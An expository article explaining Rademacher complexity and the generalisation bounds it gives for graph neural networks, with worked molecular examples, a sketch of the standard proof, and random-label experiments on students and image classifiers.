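# Rademacher Complexity as a Generalisation Bound for Graph Neural Networks

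## Graph neural networks, the generalisation gap and random labels

Rademacher complexity measures how flexible a set of functions is. It comes from statistical learning theory, which studies when a model that fits some examples will also work on others. To calculate it, one replaces the true labels in a dataset with coin flips and finds how well the best function in the set can match them, on average over the flips. If the set contains a good match for almost any sequence of flips, a good match to the true labels is weak evidence of a real pattern.

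Graph neural networks (GNNs) take as input a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) lists drug design, weather forecasting and combinatorial optimisation among their uses. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) still calls the theory of GNNs nascent. A GNN that does well on its training graphs may do worse on new ones, and since 2020 researchers have used Rademacher complexity to put an upper limit on how much worse.

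### Graphs, messages and the readout

Every node in such a graph has a list of numbers called its features. A molecule can be represented this way, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. In the molecular datasets of the *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a public collection of graph-learning tasks, each atom has nine features, including its atomic number, its formal charge and whether it is in a ring.

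The nodes of a graph have no natural order. A chemist can list the atoms of hydrogen cyanide as hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen or as nitrogen, carbon, hydrogen, and a model that predicts a property of the molecule has to give the same answer both times. An ordinary neural network takes its input as a list with fixed positions, so its answer can change when the atoms are reordered.

Most GNNs meet this requirement through message passing. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) rewrote at least eight earlier models in one common form, the message passing neural network. Variants of it predicted 13 properties of about 130,000 small organic molecules, and on 11 of the 13 they matched a computationally intensive quantum-mechanical simulation to within the accuracy that chemists require.

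A message-passing layer computes a new vector for every node. Aggregation combines the vectors of the node's neighbours into a single message, and the update then combines that message with the node's own vector:

a(v) = sum of M(h(v), h(u)) over all neighbours u of v

h′(v) = U(h(v), a(v))

Here h(v) is the current vector of node v, a(v) is the message, and M and U are functions with trainable weights. Every node uses the same M and U, so one layer works on graphs of any size, and the sum does not depend on the order of the neighbours. Some architectures replace the sum with an average or a maximum. Gilmer and colleagues' version also takes a vector for each edge, which can record the type of bond.

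Hydrogen cyanide is small enough to work through by hand. Its molecule is a chain of three atoms, hydrogen–carbon–nitrogen. Give each atom one feature, its atomic number, and ignore the type of bond. Let the layer be h′(v) = ReLU(w₁ · h(v) + w₂ · sum of the neighbours' values), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and set w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. Two such layers with the same weights give:

| | Hydrogen | Carbon | Nitrogen | Sum |
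|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| After layer 1 | 1 + 0.5 · 6 = 4 | 6 + 0.5 · (1 + 7) = 10 | 7 + 0.5 · 6 = 10 | 24 |
| After layer 2 | 4 + 0.5 · 10 = 9 | 10 + 0.5 · (4 + 10) = 17 | 10 + 0.5 · 10 = 15 | 41 |

After one layer, the number at the hydrogen atom depends only on hydrogen and carbon. After two it also depends on nitrogen, because the carbon's 10 already includes half of the nitrogen's 7. Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, states the general rule that after t layers, a node's vector encodes the part of the graph within t steps of that node. Three quantities from this example also appear in the bounds for GNNs. The number of layers L is 2. The width r, the number of entries in each node's vector, is 1, whereas real networks use dozens or hundreds. The maximum degree d, the largest number of neighbours of any node, is 2, at the carbon atom.

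The last step for a molecule is the readout, which combines all the node vectors into one output for the whole graph. In the table the readout is the sum, 41. An average or a maximum would also work, since neither depends on the order of the nodes. A final function with its own weights turns the result into a prediction, such as "toxic" if β · 41 + b is positive and "not toxic" otherwise.

Some tasks need no readout. In a social network where each node is a person, the aim may be to predict everyone's political affiliation from the few people who have stated theirs. The graph neural network then applies its final function to each node's vector separately. A chemist can treat molecules as independent draws from a large pool, but the members of one social network affect one another's vectors, and Vasileiou and colleagues remark that treating nodes as independent draws is neither widely accepted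 nor particularly intuitive. The definitions below are for labels of whole graphs and need modification for the transductive setting, where the task is to label the nodes of one fixed graph.

### Training loss, expected loss and the gap between them

Toxicity is a typical example of a property predicted for a whole graph, in this case a molecule. The Tox21 dataset, a common source of toxicity data, covers 12 laboratory assays. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (2025), a leaderboard for the dataset, includes a GNN that predicts all 12 results for a molecule at once. Labels in the field range from yes-or-no safety labels to continuous dose–response measurements, according to *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026). A single yes-or-no label is enough here, with y = +1 for toxic and y = −1 for not toxic.

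The training data are m molecules G₁, …, Gₘ with their labels y₁, …, yₘ. The standard assumption is that these pairs come independently from one distribution, which nobody knows, and that future molecules will come from the same one. A loss function scores each prediction. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a function f that maps molecules to predictions, three quantities follow:

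- The training loss is the average loss of f over the m training molecules.
- The expected loss is the average loss of f over the whole distribution.
- The generalisation gap is the expected loss minus the training loss.

Suppose a GNN misclassifies 20 of its 1,000 training molecules and would misclassify 15% of all molecules from the same distribution. Its training loss is 0.02, its expected loss is 0.15 and its generalisation gap is 0.13. A chemist can compute the training loss exactly but can only estimate the expected loss, usually with a test set of molecules kept out of training. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap that holds with high probability and requires no test set. Vasileiou and colleagues define the gap as the absolute difference between the two losses, but the signed difference is more convenient here because a model that does better on new molecules than on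 its training molecules is no cause for concern.

Drug discovery often breaks the assumption that old and new molecules share a distribution. The *Open Graph Benchmark* compares two ways of choosing test molecules from Tox21. The random split picks them at random, while the scaffold split separates molecules by their structural core, so that the test molecules differ in structure from the training ones. Models are scored by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random toxic molecule above a random non-toxic one. The best GNN of the benchmark's main type scored 86.0% on the random split and 77.6% on the scaffold split. The generalisation gap as defined above concerns only random test sets, so a small gap does not rule out the further loss of about eight points on the scaffold split.

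Even when the assumption holds, a low training loss can mean very little. A model that stores the label of every training molecule and answers "not toxic" for all others has a training loss of 0. The loss would still be 0 if the labels had been shuffled at random before training, so it is no evidence that the model can predict toxicity. The same problem arises, less severely, for any model that can represent many functions. For one function fixed in advance, the average loss over many independent molecules is close to the expected loss, by a standard inequality for sums of independent variables. But training picks the function after looking at the molecules, so the inequality no longer applies directly, as Vasileiou and colleagues point out. One solution is to bound the difference between the training loss and the expected loss for every function that training could have picked.

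That set of functions is the hypothesis class, F. In the hydrogen cyanide example, each choice of w₁, w₂, β and b gives a function from molecules to predictions, and F contains the functions for all permitted choices. The definition of F specifies which choices are permitted. Theorists usually fix the architecture and limit the size of the weights, for instance by requiring w₁ and w₂ to lie between −1 and 1.

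### Random signs as fake labels

The stored-label model gave itself away by fitting shuffled labels as easily as real ones. Rademacher complexity turns this observation into a number for any hypothesis class. The version on a given sample S = (G₁, …, Gₘ), the empirical Rademacher complexity, is

R_S(F) = average over σ of [ supremum over f in F of (1/m) · (σ₁ f(G₁) + … + σₘ f(Gₘ)) ]

Each σᵢ is a Rademacher variable, an independent random sign that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It acts as a fake label for molecule Gᵢ, so a coin flip decides whether the molecule counts as toxic.

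The product σᵢ f(Gᵢ) measures agreement between the prediction and the fake label. If f outputs only +1 and −1, the product is +1 when the two match and −1 when they differ. Its average over the sample is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches, which equals 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate on the fake labels. For four molecules with fake labels (+1, −1, −1, +1) and predictions (+1, −1, +1, +1), the products are +1, +1, −1 and +1, so e is 1/4 and the average is 0.5.

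The supremum is the highest such average that functions in F can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, for this particular sequence of signs. A different sequence may have a different best function. The outer average is taken over all 2ᵐ sequences, each equally likely. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, a chapter of *Foundations of Machine Learning* by Mehryar Mohri, Afshin Rostamizadeh and Ameet Talwalkar, describes the result as a measure of how well the class correlates with random noise on S.

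For functions that output +1 or −1, the value lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that F contains a perfect fit for every possible set of fake labels. The definition also covers the real-valued scores that GNNs often produce before any cut-off, but the size of the scores then matters as well as their signs. In *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) list the basic rule that multiplying every function in a class by a constant c multiplies the complexity by |c|. Without a limit on the weights, a network could often scale up its scores indefinitely, and the complexity would be infinite. This is one reason bounds for neural networks include assumptions about the size of the weights.

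The formula does not include the true labels, so its value is the same for predicting toxicity and solubility if the molecules and the hypothesis class are the same. The definition also applies to other sets of functions, including the loss class, which is formed by applying the loss to each function in F. The complexity of the loss class can depend on the true labels.

The empirical Rademacher complexity depends on which molecules are in the sample. Its average over all samples of size m from the distribution is the Rademacher complexity, R_m(F). Computing this average exactly requires knowing the distribution. Vasileiou and colleagues single out the bound that uses the empirical version because every term in it depends on available data.

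### Two molecules and four sign patterns

Two molecules have only four sign patterns, so we can list them all. Let G₁ be hydrogen cyanide and G₂ water, and consider three hypothesis classes. The smallest contains one function, which correctly outputs +1 for hydrogen cyanide and −1 for water. Another contains the two constant functions, one that outputs +1 for every molecule and one that outputs −1. The largest contains functions that produce all four labelings of the pair. Each entry in the table is the best average agreement with the signs that the class can achieve, that is, the supremum of (σ₁ f(G₁) + σ₂ f(G₂)) / 2 over the class.

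| Signs (σ₁, σ₂) | One function | Two constants | All four labelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (+1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, +1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average, R_S(F) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Any single function scores 0, because whatever it gains on one sign pattern it loses on the opposite one. One of the two constants fits perfectly when both signs agree, but when they differ, either constant gets one molecule right and one wrong. The third class always contains a perfect fit. A class with only three of the four labelings would score 0.75.

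Rademacher complexity depends on the set of output patterns a class can produce on the sample, regardless of how many functions or weights it has. A class of a million networks that all agree with one another on both molecules has complexity 0. The choice of molecules also matters. If G₂ were a second copy of hydrogen cyanide, every GNN would have to give both molecules the same output, so only the patterns (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) would be possible and any class of GNNs would have complexity at most 0.5. Message-passing networks also can't separate different graphs that get the same colour in a procedure called the 1-WL test, which limits their complexity in the same way.

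The value also depends on the sample size. For the two constant functions, it falls from 0.5 with two molecules to 0.375 with four and about 0.08 with a hundred, because the share of heads in a long run of coin flips is usually close to half. For a class that can produce every labeling of the sample, such as the stored-label models, it stays at 1 however large m is. The useful classes are those whose value falls as m grows, since a lower value gives a tighter limit on the generalisation gap.

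Published values are not always comparable, because authors use slightly different definitions. Ayday and colleagues take the absolute value of the sum before the supremum. Under their definition, the single function in the table scores 0.5 instead of 0, because a function that disagrees with every fake label counts as a perfect match. The other two classes keep their scores. In general, the absolute value changes nothing if the class contains the negative of each of its functions. Bartlett and Mendelson also take the absolute value, but divide by m/2 rather than m, which doubles the three scores to 1, 1 and 2.

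Rademacher complexity is a property of a class of functions on a sample. A single trained network is a class with one member, so its complexity is 0 however accurate it is. When researchers speak of the Rademacher complexity of a GNN, they mean that of the class of all functions its architecture can compute under the stated limits on the weights. Training does not change this value, so a trained network and one with random weights have the same complexity if they share an architecture, weight limits and training molecules. Bartlett and Mendelson list the rule that a subset of a class never has a higher complexity than the class itself, so tightening the limits on the weights can lower the value but cannot raise it.

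The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, an older measure of a class's flexibility, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible yes-or-no way. It ignores the distribution of the data, so a set of molecules that chemists are very unlikely to encounter counts as much as a set of common ones.

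## Why a lower value gives a better guarantee

Rademacher complexity is useful because it appears in an upper limit on the expected loss. The standard theorem covers any loss between 0 and 1, including the zero-one loss. Fix a hypothesis class F and a small probability δ, then draw m graphs with their labels independently from one distribution. In the form that *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives, with probability at least 1 − δ every function f in F satisfies

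expected loss of f ≤ training loss of f + 2 · R_S(loss class) + 3 · √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

The second term is the complexity term, and the last one, the confidence term, depends only on δ and m.

Suppose a GNN misclassifies 2% of its 1,000 training molecules, the loss class has complexity 0.05, and δ is 0.05. The limit on the expected loss is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.13 = 0.25, so at most a quarter of new molecules would get the wrong label. Reducing the complexity to 0.01, with everything else unchanged, would lower the limit to 0.17.

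The probability δ concerns the random choice of training molecules. If many chemists each collected their own random sample of 1,000, the inequality would hold for at least about 95% of these samples. When it holds, it covers all functions in F at once, so a chemist can apply it to whichever function training produced.

### A second sample that exists only in the proof

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, explain the random signs with a thought experiment. To estimate the generalisation gap of one function, a chemist could split the m molecules at random into two halves and compare the average losses on them. The difference between the two averages is (2/m) · (σ₁ℓ₁ + … + σₘℓₘ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on molecule i, and σᵢ is +1 if that molecule is in the first half and −1 if it is in the second. The definition of Rademacher complexity uses the same sum, but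 without the factor 2 and with signs chosen by independent coin flips, which rarely give exactly equal halves.

The proof uses two full samples instead of two halves. It starts from the worst gap, which is the largest value of expected loss minus training loss over all f in F. Because losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one molecule in the sample changes the training loss of each f by at most 1/m, and therefore changes the worst gap by at most 1/m.

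By McDiarmid's inequality, any function of m independent inputs with this property exceeds its average by more than t with probability at most exp(−2mt²). Setting this bound equal to δ/2 gives t = √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). So with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the worst gap on the chemist's sample is at most t above the average worst gap over all samples.

That average still involves the expected loss, which depends on the unknown distribution. To remove it, the proof introduces a second sample S′ of m new molecules that nobody ever collects. Binghamton University's *Rademacher complexity*, a course text, uses the common name "ghost sample". The expected loss of f is the loss of f on S′, averaged over all possible S′. If we now let the choice of f depend on S′ as well as on S, the supremum can only grow, so

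average worst gap ≤ average over S and S′ of [ supremum over f in F of (loss of f on S′ − loss of f on S) ]

We pair each molecule in S with the one in the same position in S′, then flip a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. Both molecules come from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the average unchanged. Each swap reverses the sign of one difference in the sum, so we can put a Rademacher variable σᵢ in front of each difference. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the expression is at most the sum of two parts, one involving only S′ and the other only S. Each part equals the Rademacher complexity R_m of the loss class, because −σᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ. Together they give the factor of 2 in the theorem.

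The exchange also shows why the guarantee covers only new molecules from the same distribution as the training set. If they came from a different distribution, swapping one for a training molecule would change the average. Jegelka lists differences in graph size, degree or range of features as typical distribution shifts for GNNs.

R_m is an average over all possible samples, so the proof uses McDiarmid's inequality again to replace it with R_S, the value on the chemist's own sample. Changing one molecule changes R_S(loss class) by at most 1/m, so R_m is at most R_S + t, except with probability δ/2. The bound contains 2R_m, so this replacement adds 2t to the t from the first use of the inequality, making 3t in total. Each use fails with probability at most δ/2, so both hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

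Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, wrote this argument in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, and a computer has checked every line. Their main difficulty was a condition that textbooks tend to assume without stating. A class of networks with continuous weights has uncountably many members, and probability theory might not be able to assign probabilities to the worst gap over such a class. They show that the problem disappears if, among other mild conditions, the functions vary continuously with their weights.

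### From the loss class to the network

The theorem uses the complexity of the loss class, while a GNN architecture determines the hypothesis class F. Talagrand's contraction lemma connects the two. For a molecule with a known label, the loss converts the network's score into a number. If this conversion never magnifies the difference between two scores by more than a factor c, then

R_S(loss class) ≤ c · R_S(F)

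The smallest such c is the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

The lemma takes a few lines to prove for a single molecule. When the sign is +1, the best function is the one with the highest loss, and when it is −1, the best is the one with the lowest. The complexity is therefore half the spread of losses that the class can produce on that molecule. Likewise, the complexity of F is half the spread of scores, and the spread of losses is at most c times the spread of scores. For m molecules, the proof in Bandeira and colleagues' book repeats this argument, replacing the loss with the score on one molecule at a time. The lemma allows a different conversion for every molecule, so toxic and non-toxic molecules can each have their own, and the result does not depend on the true labels.

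Three common losses behave differently here.

**Cross-entropy** is the usual training loss for classification. For a yes-or-no label and a score f(G), it equals ln(1 + exp(−y · f(G))). Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the loss class is no more complex than F. But the theorem applies only to bounded losses, and cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the weight limits keep all scores between −5 and 5, the loss has a range of width 5, and the confidence term for 1,000 molecules grows fivefold, from 0.13 to 0.64. The theorem also then bounds the expected cross-entropy rather than the error rate.

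The zero-one loss has no finite Lipschitz constant as a function of a real-valued score, because a tiny change in the score across zero changes the loss by a full unit, so the lemma gives no bound. If the functions in F output only +1 and −1, however, the loss is exactly (1 − y · f(G))/2. The constant 1/2 averages to zero over the random signs, and multiplying a random sign by −y doesn't change its distribution. The class of losses therefore has half the complexity of F, and the theorem's factor of 2 cancels the half, so the complexity term is R_S(F).

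**The margin loss** handles real-valued scores while still limiting the error rate. Let f(G) be the network's score for "toxic" minus its score for "not toxic". The margin y · f(G) is then the lead of the correct label over the wrong one, and it is negative if the prediction is wrong. For a chosen threshold γ, the margin loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when it is above γ, and falls in a straight line in between. It is never below the zero-one loss, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. Putting these facts together gives

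expected error rate ≤ average margin loss on the training data + (2/γ) · R_S(F) + 3 · √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

A larger γ shrinks the complexity term but counts more of the correctly classified molecules as partial errors. With R_S(F) = 0.05, the complexity term is 0.10 at γ = 1 and 0.40 at γ = 0.25. Dividing by γ also corrects for the scale of the scores. If we multiply all scores in F by ten, the complexity and the margins both grow tenfold, and the bound stays the same if we also multiply γ by ten. For a network with real-valued scores, R_S(F) therefore means little unless we know how large the margins are.

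### Why published constants differ

Papers state the theorem with a factor of 1, 2 or 4 in front of the complexity, and much of this variation comes from conventions. Vasileiou and colleagues use functions that output 0 and 1, while the textbook uses −1 and +1. Using 0 and 1 halves the complexity, so their 2 · R_S(F) equals the textbook's R_S(F). Their confidence term, which goes back to a 2003 source, has a factor of 2, while the two applications of McDiarmid's inequality above give 3.

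Sonoda and colleagues take absolute values inside the supremum and assume that every function lies between −b and b. This range is 2b wide, so when b is 1, replacing one molecule has twice the effect. They also keep R_m in the bound, so they need McDiarmid's inequality only once. Lecture slides from the University of Washington define the complexity without dividing by the number of examples, so their values are m times larger and the bound includes the division instead.

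| Source | Functions | Complexity term | Confidence term | Its value at δ = 0.05, m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* | Loss from 0 to 1 | 2 · R_S(loss class) | 3 · √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) | 0.13 |
| Same | Loss from 0 to 1 | 2 · R_m(loss class) | √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) | 0.04 |
| Same | Outputs ±1, zero-one loss | R_S(F) | 3 · √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) | 0.13 |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | Outputs 0 or 1, zero-one loss | 2 · R_S(F) | √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) | 0.09 |
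| Sonoda and colleagues, b = 1 | Loss from −1 to 1 | 2 · R_m(loss class), with absolute values | √(2 ln(1/δ)/m) | 0.08 |

The second row has the smallest confidence term, but nobody can calculate R_m without knowing the distribution.

### What more graphs buy

Both terms after the training loss depend on m. The confidence term does not depend on the network. At δ = 0.05, it is about 0.30 for 188 graphs, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.04 for 10,000, and getting it below 0.01 takes about 166,000 graphs. With 188 graphs, the theorem therefore cannot guarantee an error rate below about 30%, even for a network with no training errors and a class with complexity 0. Requiring more certainty increases the term comparatively little. With 1,000 graphs, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it from 0.13 to about 0.18.

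The complexity term often falls at the same rate, as 1/√m. In a simple case, a GNN's message-passing layers stay fixed and training adjusts only the final weights β. The readout turns each molecule into a vector h, and the score is the inner product of β and h. If β has length at most B and every h has length at most C, Bandeira and colleagues' bound for linear functions gives R_S(F) ≤ BC/√m.

The square root comes from a random walk. For a given sequence of signs, the best β points in the same direction as the vector σ₁h₁ + … + σₘhₘ, so the supremum is B/m times the length of that vector. The vector is the sum of m steps, each of length at most C. Because the signs are random, the steps mostly cancel, and the average length of the sum is at most C√m. Multiplying by B/m gives a bound of BC/√m, which halves when the number of molecules quadruples. When the message-passing layers are also trained,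 the bounds still contain the 1/√m factor, multiplied by factors for depth, width and degree.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint*, show that this kind of bound usually cannot fall faster than 1/√m. When the definition uses absolute values, the complexity of the loss class cannot fall faster than this if the loss of some function in F varies from example to example. The true expected loss can fall faster. For the squared loss, and a simple enough class that contains a perfect predictor, they give a bound that falls almost as fast as 1/m.

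If a class can fit every labeling, its complexity stays at 1 no matter how large m is, so with the zero-one loss the bound on the error rate is above 1. This bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bandeira and colleagues write that Rademacher bounds for large neural networks are often huge and hence vacuous, because they measure the worst case over the whole class.

### When lower is not better

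The theorem bounds the expected loss by a sum that includes the training loss. The following example uses the zero-one loss to compare three classes of functions that output +1 or −1, on 1,000 training molecules, half of them toxic. The values for the GNN are invented for illustration.

| Class | Lowest training loss | R_S(F) | Confidence term | Limit on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two constant functions | 0.500 | 0.025 | 0.129 | 0.654 |
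| A GNN with limited weights | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.129 | 0.349 |
| Every labeling possible | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.129 | 1.129 |

The constants have by far the lowest complexity, so their training loss is a reliable guide to their expected loss. Both losses are about 0.5, which is no better than a coin flip. The GNN has eight times the complexity but a much better guarantee on its expected loss.

Ayday and colleagues describe this trade-off for GNNs by splitting the error into two parts. The inductive bias is the lowest expected loss that any function in F achieves. The estimation error is the additional loss from picking a function using a finite sample, and the Rademacher complexity limits only this part. In the example, the constants have an inductive bias of about 0.5 and almost no estimation error. More training molecules would reduce the estimation error further but not the bias. A GNN architecture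 with more layers or wider vectors can lower the bias but also raises the complexity.

The split holds when training finds the function with the lowest training loss in F. That function's training loss is at most that of the best function in F, and the best function's training loss is close to its expected loss because the best function does not depend on the sample. If training stops at a worse function, the argument no longer connects the result to the inductive bias. The original theorem still applies because it holds for every f in F, whatever its training loss.

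**Choosing the class after seeing the data** can make the complexity arbitrarily low, but it invalidates the guarantee. A chemist could train the stored-label model, which answers "not toxic" for every new molecule, and then define F to contain only that model. The complexity and the training loss would both be 0, and the formula would give an error rate of at most 13%. If half of all molecules are toxic, the true error rate on new molecules is about 50%. The proof fails at the step that exchanges molecules between S and S′, because a different sample would have produced a different class. For this reason, *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) states the exchange argument for a set of hypotheses that does not depend on the data. The number of layers, the weight limits and the threshold γ also need to be fixed in advance.

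In practice people try several settings and keep the best. A simple way to account for this is to list the candidate classes beforehand and divide δ among them. With ten classes, each gets δ/10, and the confidence term for 1,000 molecules rises from 0.13 to 0.16. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin treat the general case, where a large class contains a series of increasingly complex subclasses. Each subclass r has a penalty p_r at least as large as its worst gap in either direction, and the method picks the subclass with the lowest sum of training loss and penalty. The chosen function's expected loss is then at most the smallest value, over all subclasses, of the inductive bias plus 2p_r. The training data can be used to choose the complexity because the penalties bound the gap for every subclass.

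Another approach lets the hypothesis class depend on the training algorithm and the sample, but its bounds have larger constants. *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity* (2023) gives such a bound for losses with range b. It adds 4 times the largest complexity over possible samples to a confidence term of b · √(8 ln(2/δ)/m), which is 0.17 for 1,000 molecules, b = 1 and δ = 0.05.

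Published values are also hard to compare because they are usually upper bounds on R_S(F). Computing R_S(F) exactly requires finding the best fit to random signs, which is the same problem as minimising the training error and is computationally hard for some classes, as *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* points out. If one architecture has a lower published value than another, it may have a lower complexity, or its bound may just be tighter.

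**The worst function and the trained one** can be far apart. A high complexity does show that something in the class generalises badly. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin give a two-sided version of the theorem, for losses between 0 and 1 and with absolute values in the definition:

½ · R_m(loss class) − √(ln 2 / (2m)) ≤ average worst gap ≤ 2 · R_m(loss class)

Here the worst gap is the largest difference between the two losses in either direction. For a class that can fit every labeling of any 1,000 molecules, the complexity of the loss class is about 0.5, so the average worst gap is at least 0.23. Some functions in such a class therefore have large gaps, but training need not pick one of them. The true labels and the training algorithm can lead training to functions with small gaps, and neither affects the complexity of F.

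Shrinking the class to the functions that training actually produces does not always fix this. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed examples where it fails, using linear classifiers and neural networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. In these examples, every classifier in the reduced set has a test error below some small ε, yet a bound on the absolute gap that covers the whole set is larger than 1 − ε, which is close to useless. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), adds that such bounds may still work when gradient descent runs with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

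## Measuring the capacity to fit noise by training on random labels

To use the theorem, a chemist needs a value for R_S(F). The definition doubles as a recipe for an experiment:

1. Keep the m training molecules and throw away their labels.
2. Flip a coin for each molecule to give it a fake label, +1 or −1.
3. Train the network from scratch to predict the fake labels.
4. Record the correlation (1/m) · (σ₁ f(G₁) + … + σₘ f(Gₘ)) on the same molecules.
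5. Repeat with new coin flips and average the correlations.

Estimating an average from random draws like this is called Monte Carlo estimation. For outputs of +1 and −1, the correlation is 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, or equivalently 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy. An accuracy of 0.80 gives a correlation of 0.60, and an accuracy of 0.50, which is what guessing achieves on balanced labels, gives 0.

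The experiment needs few repeats. Suppose for now that training always finds the best function in F, and that all outputs lie between −1 and 1. Reversing one fake label then changes the supremum by at most 2/m. By McDiarmid's inequality, the result of a single draw lies within

√(2 ln(2/δ) / m)

of the average over all sign sequences, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 molecules and δ = 0.05 this is 0.09. Averaging k independent draws replaces m with k · m, so ten draws bring it down to 0.03. With only 188 molecules, one draw is accurate to 0.20 and ten draws to 0.06.

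### Why the estimate is too low

In practice, training finds a good function but not the best one. Gradient descent can stop at weights that fit the random labels worse than others would. It also usually minimises cross-entropy, and the function that minimises it may not match the most labels. As long as the weights stay within the permitted limits, the trained network is in F, so its correlation with the random labels cannot exceed the supremum over F. Apart from sampling error, the experiment therefore gives a lower bound on R_S(F), while the theorem requires the exact value or an upper bound.

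The difference can be large. Suppose a GNN makes 2% errors on the true labels of 1,000 molecules and reaches 60% accuracy on random ones. The estimate is 0.20, and the theorem then gives a limit of 0.35 on the error rate. If a better optimiser could have reached 80% on the random labels, which the experiment does not rule out, the complexity is at least 0.60 and the limit is at least 0.75. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, say the supremum makes exact evaluation intractable in practical settings.

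The estimate can only err by being too low, so a high value is more informative than a low one. If networks in F fit 99% of random labels, R_S(F) is at least about 0.98, and getting a useful bound from it requires a smaller class, because a better proof can't reduce R_S(F) itself.

If a GNN's message-passing layers are fixed and training adjusts only the final weights β, the supremum is exactly B/m times the length of the vector σ₁h₁ + … + σₘhₘ, where B is the limit on the length of β and hᵢ is the readout vector of molecule i. A chemist can draw the signs, add up the signed vectors and measure the length of the sum without any training. If the scores lie between −1 and 1, the average over the draws plus the sampling allowance is a valid upper bound on R_S(F), with a small share of δ set aside for the chance that it fails.

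### Students who learned random categories

The procedure works for any learner that can study labelled examples. *Human Rademacher Complexity* (Zhu, Rogers and Gibson, 2009) applied it to 80 undergraduates. Each student got a sheet with 5, 10, 20 or 40 items, either computer-generated shapes or English words, each marked A or B at random. The students had three minutes to study the sheet and did not know that the labels were random. They then did ten arithmetic problems, which kept them from rehearsing the list, and sorted the same items into A and B without seeing the labels.

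Nobody can search through all the rules a person might think of, so Zhu and colleagues assumed that each student used the best rule available to them. They also assumed that all students share one hypothesis class, so that they could average across them. They use Bartlett and Mendelson's definition, which includes a factor of 2 and an absolute value. The table halves their figures to remove the factor of 2. Every value except the one for five words comes from subtracting the confidence term from their published bounds. The last column is the average score of a student who guesses blindly, which is above 0 because of the absolute value.

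| Items on the sheet | Shapes | Words | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

With 40 shapes, the students did barely better than guessing. With 40 words, they still remembered some labels, probably because they knew more about words and could invent more rules. One student decided that the category depended on whether a word contained the letter T. Another made up a story in which a queen sits in a meadow until someone throws a grenade. Almost everyone found a rule for five items, while about half of those with 40 said they thought the labels were random.

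Zhu and colleagues then gave real categories to 40 other students, tested each on 100 new items, and put the measured complexity into the generalisation bound. Every student's error rate was below the resulting limit, but for 22 of the 40 this was guaranteed, because the limit was above 1 and an error rate cannot be. The most informative case was a simple division of 40 shapes into spiky and smooth, where the limits ranged from 0.34 to 0.39 and the error rates from 0.01 to 0.14.

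The groups with higher measured complexity also overfitted more. Five students learned to separate short words from long ones using only five examples. All of them sorted those examples perfectly, then got between 26% and 69% of the new words wrong. This is good evidence that the measurement tracks overfitting in people. The bounds are still not guaranteed, because a student who did not use their best rule would have lowered the complexity estimate.

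### Image networks that fit every label

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. An Inception-type network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78% on test images, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels with training settings that had not been tuned for random labels.

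Zhang and colleagues concluded that the empirical Rademacher complexity of such networks is about 1 and that the resulting bound is trivial. Their tasks had many classes, while the definition uses two, but they expected the same behaviour with two. Training on random labels estimates the complexity from below, but this does not matter here because the estimate is already close to the maximum of 1.

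The comparison with the true labels is a harder problem for the bound. With the same images, architecture and training settings, the Inception network trained on the true labels also reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was 85.75%. The generalisation gap was therefore about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. R_S(F) is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the labels. A bound built only from R_S(F) and the number of images must hold in both cases, so it cannot guarantee a gap much below 90 points for the network trained on the true labels.

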